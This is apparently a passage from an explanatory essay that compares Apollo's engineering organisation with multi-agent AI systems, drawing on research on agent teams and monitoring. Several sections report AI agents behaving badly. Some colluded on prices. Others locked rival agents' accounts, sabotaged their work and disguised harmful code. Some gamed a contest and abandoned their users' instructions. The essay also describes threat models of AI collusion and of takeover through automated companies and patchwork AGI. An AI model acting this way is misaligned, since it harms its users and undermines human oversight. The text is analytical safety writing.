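| Any two can communicate freely | Designers limit communication |
| They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
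| All of them know these facts | They do not share this knowledge |

He argues that good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. For example, a project gets better answers from a variety of planners and critics, and more consistent answers from models that do not change between tasks.

A varied group of AI critics is more likely to report a dishonest plan than a larger group who all respond the same way. If 20 critics each have a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plan and act independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If they are copies of one model that always react alike, the chance is 90 per cent, however many copies there are.

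Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, people should not expect to be able to prevent it. The systems might predict one another's decisions without exchanging messages, and find a way to cooperate their designers had not considered. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that a system can perform tasks brilliantly without being a mind with interests to protect. Neither has shown what very capable systems would do, though experiments with current ones offer some evidence.

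### Parts that cannot resign

Apollo was made up of people, who could resign, as Holmes did, or leak a document, as somebody did with the Phillips Report. They also had professional reputations and lives outside the programme, which gave them reasons to refuse an order they thought wrong.

An AI component has no family or career, and it can leak information or refuse a task only if its training and connections allow it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts the lack of personal ambition as an advantage because AI systems could be more stable and transparent than people in every role. Such systems would have prevented some of Apollo's troubles. For example, a monitoring system with no career to protect might have reported to Webb that the second stage was late.

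However, a component that never refuses is also useful to someone who wants to do harm. NASA's leaders needed thousands of people to cooperate, but a leader whose staff were obedient AI systems would need far fewer. Drexler acknowledges that even AI guaranteed to behave well would not ensure safety, since the people who deploy it may be malicious. His main answer is to use AI to build strong defences against them. A project could also give some monitors the authority to stop work and report to an outside body, which would replace part of the check that human staff provide.

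### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and a program combined their results. In the second they talked to each other, in the third they worked through a coordinator, and in the fourth they did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same.

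These were some of the changes relative to a single agent:

| Task | Type of team | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | With a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk to one another | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four types | −39% to −70% |

The percentages are relative, so a 70 per cent fall would take a success rate of 50 per cent down to 15. Separate agents can study different parts of a company's finances at the same time. In the planning game, each step limits the next, and an agent that receives only a summary of earlier steps may lack information it needs. Dividing a fixed amount of computing among the agents also left each with less for its own reasoning.

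Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. By the study's measure, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the work. This supports Drexler's emphasis on checking, though the teams with coordinators were also more centralised.

Kim and colleagues used their measurements to predict which arrangement would do best, and were right for 87 per cent of the configurations they had set aside for testing. They were much less able to predict how well a team would do. Their model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so a manager could use one like it to choose a team but not to guarantee a result.

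*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed because the agents repeated one another's work, were too similar, or spent too much effort on coordination. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise conversations, which is 45 for ten agents and 3,160 for eighty. Apollo's engineers dealt with the same growth in connections when they limited the wires between rocket and spacecraft.

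### Why teams of agents fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of AI teams at work and sorted their failures into 14 types. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes their collection as more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems for running such teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main categories, based on an analysis of more than 200 records:

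| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent ignores its role, or nobody has said when to stop | 42% |
| Coordination between agents | An agent ignores what another has told it, or drifts off the task | 37% |
| Checking | Nobody tests the result, or the test is wrong | 21% |

The examples follow the definitions in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026). Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because an organisation of capable people can also fail if its structure is bad. But the categories do not fully separate structure from ability, because an agent that ignores its role may have poor instructions or may be bad at following good ones.

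The teams in this collection shared a workspace and a program that directed them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep some information private, as Apollo's contractors did. This arrangement makes new kinds of failure possible, and an action that faithfully serves one agent's client can count as a failure for another agent's client. Problems such as losing a shared conversation history disappear because these agents don't have one.

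Better components cannot prevent every problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can come from interactions between components that each work as designed, so someone also has to check the whole system. The lander's radar and computer were an example on Apollo 11.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task almost as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in a hundred wrong would usually fail within the first few hundred.

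Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only what it needed for that move. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out badly formatted answers, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

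pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring one answer to lead by four takes just over four answers per move on average, so roughly quadrupling the work turns certain failure into near-certain success. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without an error and found that fairly small models were good enough. Like Simon's watchmaker Hora, they made sure that a mistake could spoil only a small piece of work.

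Voting, like averaging, cannot remove bias, and it reduces accuracy when the wrong answer is the more popular one. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to about 16 per cent.

The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a step, and the positions of the 20 disks contain everything the next agent needs to know about earlier moves, whereas agents in the game that Kim and colleagues used lost information when they passed work on. MAKER therefore supports Drexler's claim that many small, bounded tasks can add up to a reliable large one, but people did the planning that produced those tasks. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent could also have solved the puzzle by writing a short program, though their aim was to test long chains of model decisions.

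### Bug hunters and game builders

Anthropic tested larger and less orderly groups of agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) first describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The 45 agents each had their own virtual computer, received the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

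With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group of agents found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Agents working separately found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would find more than using either alone.

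The agents in the search barely depended on one another. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy adventure game in 12 hours, which required their code to work together. Some groups were only told to form teams. Others had set roles, such as programming, art and testing, or had one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad. They had baffling controls, were very hard to learn and ran at unplayable speeds.

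The models differed in how they worked together. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, and failed to combine most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their changes. Coordination can therefore improve from one model to the next, but the games were not good even when the agents coordinated smoothly.

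The failure of assigned roles is a limited warning for Drexler. Calling an agent a tester does not give it the power to reject bad work. In Apollo, a change board could stop a change, and nobody could bypass the board by forming a different team.

### Agents that behave too much alike

Critics and planners are useful only if they can disagree. Copies of a model can all make the same bad choice, whereas a person in a crowd may be the only one to make it. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their copy of the code. When agents had to share a computer with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests.

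Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep discoveries will come from groups of agents with different ways of thinking rather than from one superintelligent agent. Anthropic's results suggest that people will have to arrange this variety deliberately. Using models from several companies or giving agents different information may help.

Agents in a group also have to share what only some of them know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Apollo had a similar problem with the radar fault,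 which only some engineers knew about.

Agents that shared too little in that experiment cooperated easily in another, in which three to eight of them sold goods at prices they chose and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public price list.

This is clear evidence that AI systems can collude without sending messages. But the experiment had most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier, including few participants, similar models, repeated rounds and visible actions. The result supports his list as much as Yudkowsky's pessimism, and it doesn't show how many of those conditions a designer would have to remove to prevent collusion.

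### Outcomes nobody chose

In Anthropic's most alarming result, three copies of a model received conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first about the others, and they soon treated one another as saboteurs. Without any user asking them to, they locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as somebody else's.

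Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. In several runs they agreed to hold a speed contest. The agent writing in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured it, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow. It would be safer for them to stop and ask their users, as some agents did.

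A harmful outcome can also arise without a fight. In 2021 Andrew Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same result whichever agents take part. In his main example, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, grow too complicated for people to regulate, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. No AI system has to plan this, and making any single system safer may not change the result, because if one company slows down, others take its customers.

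Apollo was resilient enough to survive the loss of its leaders. In Critch's example of automated companies, the same resilience would keep a harmful process going. Congress could have ended Apollo by refusing to fund it, but the automated companies would fund themselves.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do most intellectual work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that this level of ability might first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills, which they call patchwork AGI. For instance, one agent might be good at finding software flaws, another at writing persuasive messages and a third at moving money. Safety tests of each agent might show that none could run an extortion scheme alone, even though any of them could run one by hiring the other two.

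Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether people designed them or they arose on their own, and by how easily money and effects can pass between them and the human economy. People could first test agents meant for high-risk work in a sealed market. Current developments lead by default to a completely open market that nobody designed, which would be the same as letting agents operate freely in the existing economy.

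*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes certifying each agent, separating powers within an economy of agents, and monitoring the whole network for signs of general ability. Its certification rules are meant not to disadvantage the agents that follow them. Like *Artificial Organisations* and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, it does not rely on every member being trustworthy.

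These institutions would have to work differently from human ones. Anthropic notes that its agents had no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleagues who would remember them. The threat of a bad reputation does little to deter an agent whose owner can delete it and run a copy under another name, so penalties would probably have to fall on the owner. The rules would also have to cover most of the market. If the rules made careful agents slower or more expensive, and customers could hire others elsewhere, customers would take their work outside the institution because of the competition that Critch describes.
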